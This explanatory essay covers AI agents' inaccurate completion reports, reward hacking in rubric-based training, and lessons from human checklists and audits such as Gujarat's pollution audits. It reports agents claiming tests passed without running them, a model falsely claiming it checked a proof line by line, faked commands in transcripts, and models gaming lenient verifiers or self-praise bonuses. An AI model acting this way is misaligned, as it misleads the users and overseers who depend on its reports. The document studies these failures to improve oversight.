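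*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used the same collection, so its results aren't an independent confirmation. It measured how much of an agent's work the final message covers. Across 5,115 sessions, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so most actions had to go unmentioned. Readers don't need a list of every file an agent opened, but they can't reconstruct the work from the report and must trust the agent's choice of what to include.

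Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the logs supported each claim, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. They rightly draw no conclusion from this figure, because when they checked 99 of the judgements by hand, they agreed with the model only 56% of the time. The model was too lenient in most of the disagreements, so the true share of unsupported claims may be higher.

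In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The researchers checked 61 final reports against the agents' own records and found that nine (15%) claimed a completion that the records contradicted. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine errors are few, but all of them made the work look better than it was, and simple carelessness should also have produced some reports of failures that hadn't happened. Of the 33 agents produced in one set of tasks, 13 also reported outcomes that their own logs or data contradicted.

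*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) gives a much smaller example. An agent on a platform that Lei and Lei run had announced ten fixes to the platform's code, and in four cases their check didn't find the fix in the file the agent had named. By their own breakdown, the relevant code was somewhere on the system in all four cases, so the agent may just have given the wrong location, though they suggest that some fixes may not exist. The study shows that a specific claim is easy to check, but it's too small to show how often such claims are false.

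### False actions, overstated results and omissions

An agent makes a false action claim when it reports doing something it didn't do. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run them. A reader or a program can usually settle such a case by checking the log for a command that ran the tests.

An overstated result is harder to detect because the reported actions did happen. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that a developer had asked to update a pull request (a proposed change waiting for approval). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The pull request didn't change until the developer questioned the report and the agent corrected the mistake. Someone reading the log would have found the tests and the upload as reported,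 and could have found the error only by comparing the upload's destination with the one the developer needed.

A report can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. "I found three security problems" may be accurate, but the reader will probably assume that the agent looked at all 100 files. Every report leaves out most of the work, so an omission misleads only when the missing fact would change what the reader does. In OverclaimBench, the instructions included a question about the scope of the review, so the report clearly should have mentioned the unread files.

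None of these requires intent to deceive. A nurse who ticks a group of items at once may believe that the team has covered them. The pilot who called out "flaps 5" with the flaps at 1 was sincere, but the check had failed. A language model may state that everything is complete just because that is a likely way to continue a long review, whether or not it opened every file. OverclaimBench therefore defines a false claim by comparing the report with the log, regardless of the agent's motives.

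Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest another way a report can be false without deception, in which an agent describes its plan instead of what it did. They found that when an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. This could well happen, but their measure exaggerates it. It counts how many of the report's steps appear, in order, in the plan and in the log. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The calculation itself therefore produces some of the contrast between agents that kept to their plans and agents that didn't.

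Agents can also falsify records in ways that are hard to explain as mistakes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked commands, from agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts. A false report alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or falsified the record, and it misleads the user who relies on it in either case.

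### Readers' confidence in careful-sounding answers

Trusting only reports that sound careful, with details, sources or an account of the checks, won't protect readers unless such reports are more often right. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations came from someone else's question.

Tools meant to help people check can have a similar effect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), whose work Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise, ran three user studies on how people oversee agents. People found the basic logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A user of such a tool could end up more certain of a wrong judgement than someone who knew they had struggled with the raw log.

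OverclaimBench cites Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that assertive answers can seem more factual to human raters without being more factual. It also cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human ratings can make models more convincing without an equal gain in accuracy.

Longer answers can still deserve more confidence. When Palod and colleagues added a model's reasoning to its answers, people accepted more of them, and most of the increase came from right answers. Reasoning gives readers something to test, such as a step that doesn't follow. A sentence like "I carefully verified every file" adds length and reassurance, but readers can test it only by checking the log or the files. Even checkable details can mislead if they are about something other than the claim in question. The 225 passed tests were real and probably made "Done" more convincing, but they didn't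 check where the agent had uploaded its work.

The proof-review task in OverclaimBench is a particularly clear example of a model describing a careful check it had not done. The researchers gave the model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, so even a reader who knew no mathematics could have opened the file and seen that the claim about justifications was false.

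## What happens when passing the check is rewarded

Some organisations reward people for completing a checklist, for example by letting an operation start only when the form is complete. Developers similarly train language models on scores from a judge that works through a list of requirements. People and models can then be rewarded for passing the check even if their work is no better, whereas a nurse who ticks boxes only out of habit gains little from it.

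Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen when passing a check is rewarded. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular wording comes from Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

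Suppose the nurses on a ward tick boxes only to keep track of which checks they have done. Nearly every tick follows a check, so the number of ticks is a good guide to the number of checks. If the hospital then pays a bonus for complete forms, some nurses will do more checks, while others will tick boxes for checks they haven't done. The forms will look better, but each tick will be weaker evidence that a check took place.

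*When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, describes academics and managers who choose research topics to suit journals or respond strategically to student satisfaction scores. Some of the academics are just trying to survive in a demanding system.

### Paying for the part that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Their best-known example is paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher has limited time, and under this scheme an hour spent on the tested skills pays more than an hour spent on anything else.

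Their simplest result is about a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much attention the builder pays to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and has no preference about how to divide it between speed and detail.

With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour speed and will divide the time as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail. The builder then puts all the effort into speed, and the job is worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the owner can measure punctuality.

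Real builders usually take some pride in their work, so a small bonus probably wouldn't have such a drastic effect. In the more general version of the model, the right bonus is smaller if the two tasks compete for the worker's time and larger if doing one makes the other easier. Rewarding complete forms therefore does less damage if filling in a box requires doing most of the check. For example, an author has to open the article to copy out the sentence that supports a citation, but not to tick "verified".

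### When a score encourages real work

Trying to raise a score isn't always gaming. A student who studies for a test may get the same mark as one who cheats, but is doing what the teacher wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a teacher who sees only the marks can still make studying the better choice.

In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, cheating is the best use of an hour. If both count equally, studying is the best use, because it adds 4 points in total while cheating or copying adds 3.

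To get the same marks as an hour of studying, a dishonest student needs two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes altogether. The teacher can find weights that make studying worthwhile as long as

(test gain from studying / test gain from cheating) + (homework gain from studying / homework gain from copying) ≥ 1.

Here the sum is 4/3. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, the sum would be 2/3. The student could then match an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and use the other 20 minutes to raise the marks further. So no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile.

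Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that an evaluator can encourage a particular kind of effort only if no other mix of activities gives results at least as good for less effort. They also showed that if any scoring rule under which better results never lower the score can encourage that effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Their model assumes that the evaluator knows what each activity adds and that people choose the best option. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand how the evaluator decides.

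However much weight a manager gives a tick box, it doesn't reward checking over mere ticking, because a minute of ticking produces the same form as 20 minutes of checking. Checking can become the better choice only if it affects something else the manager can see, such as the result of an occasional inspection.

### The price of a false tick

Suppose a real check costs *c* and a bare tick costs *t*. Someone catches a false tick with probability *q*, and the penalty is then *F*. A person who checks pays *c*, while a person who only ticks pays *t* plus an average penalty of *qF*. Real checking is the cheaper choice when

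*qF* > *c* − *t*.

If a check takes 20 minutes, a tick takes one minute and *q* is 0.2, then 0.2 × *F* must be more than 19, so the penalty *F* must be worth more than 95 minutes of the person's time.

The reward for a complete form doesn't appear in the inequality because people get it whether or not they do the check. If a manager doubles the bonus, people have more reason to complete the form but no more reason to do the check, unless they would lose the bonus if caught skipping it. In that case the bonus is part of *F*.

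The chance of getting caught matters as much as the penalty. If an inspector catches only one false tick in 50, the penalty has to exceed 950 minutes, or nearly 16 hours. The chance is also low when only an error in the work can expose a false tick. In the medical papers that Baethge and Jergas reviewed, about 17% of citations contained an error. If readers notice a fifth of these, an author who falsely claims to have checked a citation has about a 3.4% chance of getting caught, and the penalty has to exceed nine hours.

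This also assumes that honest checkers never get punished. An inspector who sees only that an error got through can't tell a false tick from a real check that missed it. If honest checkers face the same penalty with probability *p*, the condition becomes (*q* − *p*)*F* > *c* − *t*. With *q* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.1, the required penalty doubles to 190 minutes, and it sometimes falls on people like the pilot who called out "flaps 5" in good faith.

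Many people check even without a penalty because they care about the result. If a check is worth *v* to the person doing it, the condition becomes *v* + *qF* > *c* − *t*. For a pilot, *v* is normally far more than 19 minutes, but for an author who is fairly sure of a citation, it may be close to zero. It can even be negative for an auditor whose client wants a clean report, as with the pollution auditors that factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay.

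People don't have to make this calculation consciously. Someone who skips a check and faces no consequences will probably find it easier to skip the next one. Training can shape a language model's behaviour in a similar way over many thousands of attempts.

### Training a model on a rubric

There is no answer key for most medical advice, so developers who train a model to give it often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. Another model, the judge or verifier, decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is then

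(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for listing the warning signs of something serious, 3 for advising when to see a doctor, and a penalty of 2 for recommending an unsafe dose. Avoiding the penalty counts as earning 2 points, so a response that lists the warning signs and recommends no unsafe dose, but never mentions a doctor, scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

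The model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the judge gives credit by mistake, training reinforces whatever earned it, just as it reinforces a real improvement.

Rewarding a model for passing checks can work well. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 user requests. A large model scored pairs of responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each checklist item, with programs to help check anything countable, such as the number of commas. The researchers then trained the small model to favour the higher-scoring response in each pair.

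The small model improved on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which breaks complex instructions into separate requirements, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on the same large model's scores without a checklist lowered it to 76.1%, so the checklist seems to have made the difference. Three of the benchmarks test how well a model meets specific requirements, which is close to what it trained on, but the other two test general helpfulness.

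Even here, the model showed early signs of gaming. In the first experiments, it sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added to every checklist a requirement that the response answer the request directly. They also trained on a fixed set of responses, which probably gave the model less chance to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses than training that keeps scoring new responses.

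### Credit that stronger judges rejected

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which a verifier keeps scoring the model's new responses. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. They trained the same small model on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the responses, but its grades were not used in training. The strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of rubric criteria in both subjects, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

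Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last measurement and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

These are shares of new credit only. With the strong verifier, the share showed no upward trend, although the model should run out of easy criteria there too. This makes it less likely that the share rose with the weak verifier simply because the model met the easy criteria first, leaving the ones a weak verifier is more likely to get wrong.

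Training with the weak verifier still improved the model. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues report this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but by their own figures it is about 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. They ran each set-up only once, though two larger models trained with the weak verifier showed a similar rise in rejected credit.

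The researchers also had a language model sort 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the verifier gave full credit to a response that met only some of them, as when a response had to name a treatment and explain its purpose but only named it. In 34.6%, the verifier treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it. In the other 29.4%, it gave credit for a related idea or a mention of the right topic.

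The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Some surgical staff were similarly lenient about partly completed checklists.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges usually still gave credit after the required content was removed. The researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had another model delete whatever satisfied a particular criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When the researchers deleted general statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit, respectively.

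In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credited it with asking.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Even a perfect verifier can enforce only what is in the rubric. To test how much this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the one they had trained on medical questions using the strong verifier. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

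The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding something had 8.6%, and less than half of that was for getting the facts right. The rubrics therefore rewarded completeness much more than accuracy. A model that adds another relevant point may earn credit for it and would lose little if the point is wrong. The trained model's responses were nearly three times as long as the original model's.

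However, the instructions given to the judges without a rubric may have exaggerated the difference. These judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, so a longer response could get a lower rating than a shorter one with the same share of false claims.

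This may be much of what happened. Among responses to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was about the same (−0.01). The trained model may not have become more likely to get any given fact wrong. Still, a patient who reads the longer answer will see more false claims and have to find the useful advice among them.

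Overall quality fell less with the strong verifier than with the weak one. The drop with the weak verifier was more than twice as large in medicine and about five times as large in science. But even in science, the model trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judge had no rubric.

### Signs that reward and quality have parted

Developers can't see any of this in the training reward, which usually keeps rising. One way to detect it is to have a stronger judge grade some responses from time to time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using a judge that cost 20 times as much as the one that supplied the rewards. On a separate set of hard medical questions, scores from both judges rose at first, but the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2%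 around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak.

A gap that widens as one score rises and the other falls is more informative than a constant gap, which could come from a judge that is always too generous by the same amount. Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of criteria that only the training judge credited, which averaged about 40% late in the medical training. They accept that the stronger judge might also have become less reliable as the model's style changed. The late decline was usually smaller when they changed which criteria counted at each step.

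Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write responses while it could see the rubric, then calculated how probable those responses were under the same model with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to write the same responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's score had already fallen.

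Both methods can fail to reveal that a rubric is incomplete. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge also graded with the rubric, and the other signal measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric. In the medical training with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until training ended, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Noticing this requires comparing responses without the rubric.

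### Rewarding a response for praising itself

A judge may also give a higher score to a response that vouches for its own quality, which is close to rewarding an attestation. To study such biases, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built them into a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, a response got a bonus of 0.5 if it explicitly praised itself. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

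The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to collect the bonus, but its other abilities declined. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. On a test of following instructions, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. On both tests, training with the bonus left the model worse than it was before training. The results show how much harm a reward for self-praise can do, but not how often ordinary judges give one, because the bonus was large and artificial.

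In the instruction-following training, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, responses with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good (an odds ratio of 1.09), while self-praising responses were less likely to be good (0.53). Ordinary training therefore already encouraged the words and discouraged the praise. The same relationship between quality and timing appeared across the six runs where the model learned to exploit the bonus. People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with good work. If the relationship holds more widely, models may also learn to exploit such proxies early.

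### A checklist assistant for authors

NeurIPS, a major AI conference, requires authors to complete a checklist of 15 questions about their papers, such as whether they discuss the work's limitations and report error bars. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an optional assistant that the conference tried in 2024. GPT-4 read the submitted paper along with each answer, suggested improvements and scored the answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Only the submitting authors saw the results.

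Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant. A survey afterwards drew 78 replies. Over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist. The most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate (20 of 52 comments) or too strict (14). Authors had expected more from it than they reported getting.

It is less clear whether the papers got better. In 35 of the replies, authors described specific changes they would make, such as adding details about their experiments. NeurIPS (2024) reports that authors submitted 40 papers twice and changed at least one checklist justification for 39 of them. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. A longer justification might reflect a better paper or just a fuller description of the same one, and the trial had no comparison group. In a separate test, Goldberg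 and colleagues found that the assistant's verdicts could improve without the paper improving.

That weakness does little harm while only the authors see the verdicts, because an author who misleads the assistant just gets worse advice. If reviewers relied on the verdicts, misleading the assistant might get a paper accepted. NeurIPS concluded that the assistant could help authors but would be a poor substitute for human review.

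## Audits, self-audits and the price of admitting a fault

Authors who used the NeurIPS assistant could learn of a weakness in their paper without being penalized, because nobody else saw the assessment. Most audits carry more risk. A factory may lose its electricity supply if an audit finds too much pollution, and a company that reports its own violation may be fined. Harsher penalties give people more reason to keep faults out of the report.

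### Audits as rituals

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power, an accounting professor, traces this growth to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. An auditor may be unable to judge whether a school teaches well, but can easily confirm that it has a procedure for reviewing lessons and that someone has signed the forms. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures people, whether or not it reveals much about the teaching.

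Power later extended the argument to risk management. According to a summary for REF, Britain's assessment of university research, the need to make risk systems auditable led to box-ticking, and risks that were easy to audit got more attention than difficult and complex ones.

Twenty years before Power's book, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why an organisation might keep rules that have little to do with its work. Organisations adopt formal rules partly because society expects them to, and doing so brings them legitimacy and resources. But following every rule could get in the way of the work, so organisations separate the rules from what they actually do, which sociologists call decoupling. An example is the Australian children's hospital where policy required independent double checks but nurses made them for 1% of doses. Decoupling can happen without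 anyone lying, as long as managers assume good faith and don't look too closely.

Neither account measures how much audits improve the work. If audits were only rituals, people would do the same work with or without them, and researchers can test that by assigning audits at random.

### Feedback to doctors and nurses

In health care, an audit usually measures how often clinicians do what guidelines recommend, such as prescribing a certain drug, and the clinicians then receive the results. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review updated in 2025, covers 292 randomised trials. In the 177 trials that allowed comparison with a control group, audit and feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the desired practice by a mean of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), but a median of only 2.7 points.

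The median is the middle of 558 results, all counted equally. At least a quarter of these showed no improvement, while the top quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. Large gains pull up a mean but barely move a median. For example, improvements of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 19 points have a median of 3 and a mean of 6.2. Cochrane's mean also gives more weight to larger trials and allows for trials that reported several results, which may explain part of the difference between the mean and the median. The mean is a better guide to the total benefit of many audits, while the median is a better guide to what a single hospital is likely to see.

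Audit alone may achieve less than either figure suggests. Over half of the groups in the trials also received education, and effects were larger when the audit came with more extras like this. Effects were also larger when clinicians had more room to improve, saw figures for their own work instead of their team's, and could compare themselves with top performers. Most of these patterns come from comparing one trial with another, so they are less certain than the overall effect.

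All these figures measure what clinicians did, not what happened to their patients. Suppose a drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 patients who take it. An audit that raises the share of patients who are prescribed the drug by 6.2 percentage points would then prevent about 12 heart attacks per 10,000 patients. It would prevent fewer or none if the guideline is wrong or patients don't take the drug.

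*Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire. Feedback, combined with educational visits and computer support, reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%, but it had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which depend on patients as well as doctors.

Audits can also improve outcomes. Ivers and Foy review a trial of 40 French surgical departments. Half received regular charts of their own complications, and their surgeons led team meetings about the results. The risk of a major adverse event in these departments fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with the others. These audits measured the outcome directly, so a department couldn't improve its chart just by following a procedure that didn't help patients.

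These trials suggest that audits do more than provide comfort, although the many results at or below zero suggest that some audits may provide only that. The clinicians also had fairly little to lose from a bad result, because this kind of feedback is meant to help people improve and carries no explicit rewards or penalties. Even so, Ivers and Foy cite a study in which feedback led endoscopists to game their figures to appear to meet their targets.

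### Auditors whom the factories paid

Gujarat's pollution audits were much closer to a formality. From 1996, the Indian state required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who was supposed to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

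*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors probably skipped many measurements. Plants could also choose auditors with a reputation for leniency. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

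Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in two industrial regions with 473 eligible plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things there over two years.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements at an average plant.
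3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, called backchecks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

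Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that still had ordinary audits. For particulates, such as soot and dust, the ordinary auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeated readings, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

The table combines all the pollutants, using the estimates by Duflo and colleagues.

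| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 65% | 14% |

The 29 points are the share of pollution readings that ordinary auditors falsely reported as compliant. Duflo and colleagues describe them as a share of audits, but each audit included several readings. The reform reduced this share by about 80%. The last row follows from the others if auditors never reported an excessive reading where the backcheck found an acceptable one. On that assumption, ordinary auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations, and their reports of compliance had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, lower than the ceiling of 1.89 for coding agents' claims of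 a full review. Under the reformed system, the ratio could be as high as 7.

The reform worked by changing how audit firms reported, not by finding more honest people. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year, and some had done so in the first. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports under the two systems, readings at reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

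Plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The size of this reduction depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had other evidence that the high readings were real.

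The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which reduced their pollution but often stayed over the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit but used them in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

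Over the two years, auditors reported about 83% of readings as within the limit under the ordinary system and about 68% under the reformed one. A regulator who judged the reform by those reports would have concluded that it had made the plants dirtier, when it had made them cleaner.

The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The changes may also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks. Without the backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers.

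The evidence on the bonus for accuracy is weaker. Pollution reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to existing trends, just as the bonus began. But the bonus started at every reformed plant at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The bonus also can't explain the reform's whole effect, because reported pollution was already higher at the reformed plants in the first year, when auditors got the same fee whatever their accuracy.

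In 2015, Gujarat adopted a reformed audit system statewide, with software that assigns auditors at random. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed price for their audits. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken if auditors and backcheckers began to collude.

Ordinary audits in Gujarat fit both Power's account and Meyer and Rowan's. The rules were detailed and the firms produced plenty of reports, but the reports had little connection to the pollution. The same firms reported much more accurately when accuracy no longer lost them clients, so the ritual resulted from how the state had organised the audits and could change if the state organised them differently.

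### Firms that report their own violations

An outside auditor can be independent of the plant, but a company that audits itself has to decide whether to report the problems it finds. Suppose a factory discovers that it has leaked a chemical. The fine is $100,000, and inspectors find one in ten such leaks. Keeping quiet costs the factory $10,000 on average, so reporting the leak makes financial sense only if the fine for a self-reported leak is below $10,000.

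In general, if inspectors find a violation with probability *q* and the penalty is then *F*, reporting it pays when the penalty for reporting, *R*, satisfies

*R* < *qF*.

This is similar to the condition under which a false tick benefits the person making it. If the factory is fined the full $100,000 either way, reporting never saves it money, however likely discovery is, so only conscience will make it report. If there is no fine for reported leaks, the factory will report but has less reason to prevent the next leak. A fine of $9,900 for reported leaks would encourage the factory to come forward while keeping nearly all of the original deterrent.

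Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authorities save money because they don't have to find the people who come forward, and those people face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. But a company can report only the violations it has found. A high penalty for reported violations may also discourage it from looking, since an audit could uncover a problem that managers would then have to report or hide.

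In the United States, several regulators invite firms to disclose their own violations and commit to policing themselves. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that did so later complied better with regulations and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these firms, and Toffel and Short think the improvement justified this.

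An earlier version of the study suggests that this trust should depend on a firm's history. Toffel and Short found there that facilities committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this for facilities with clean compliance records, but none for facilities with more problematic records. A disclosure may therefore be a good sign from a firm that usually obeys the rules but mean little from a frequent offender.

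*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested Meyer and Rowan's idea more directly by examining when a formal commitment to self-regulation led to better compliance. It used records from 1993 to 2003 for facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Firms were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Firms with poor compliance records were again less likely to follow through.

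Regulators tend to reward disclosure by inspecting a firm less, but close surveillance is one of the conditions under which firms keep their promises. A lower penalty is probably a safer reward than fewer inspections, because inspections also determine *q*. If inspectors stop coming, *qF* falls towards zero and hiding the next violation becomes cheaper than disclosing it. Short and Toffel likewise conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

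Firms were not randomly assigned to self-police in any of the three analyses. A firm may disclose its violations because new managers have already decided to clean up, in which case disclosure would be a sign of improvement rather than its cause. This matters much more to a regulator who hopes to improve bad firms by asking them to audit themselves than to one who only wants to know which firms to inspect.

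### Confessions from a language model

Developers can train a language model without penalizing it for admitting a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one method. After answering a user, the model receives an instruction to produce a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

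A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a coding test and then admits it, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets another for the admission. Under the same rules, a firm could keep the profit from a leak and also collect a bonus for reporting it.

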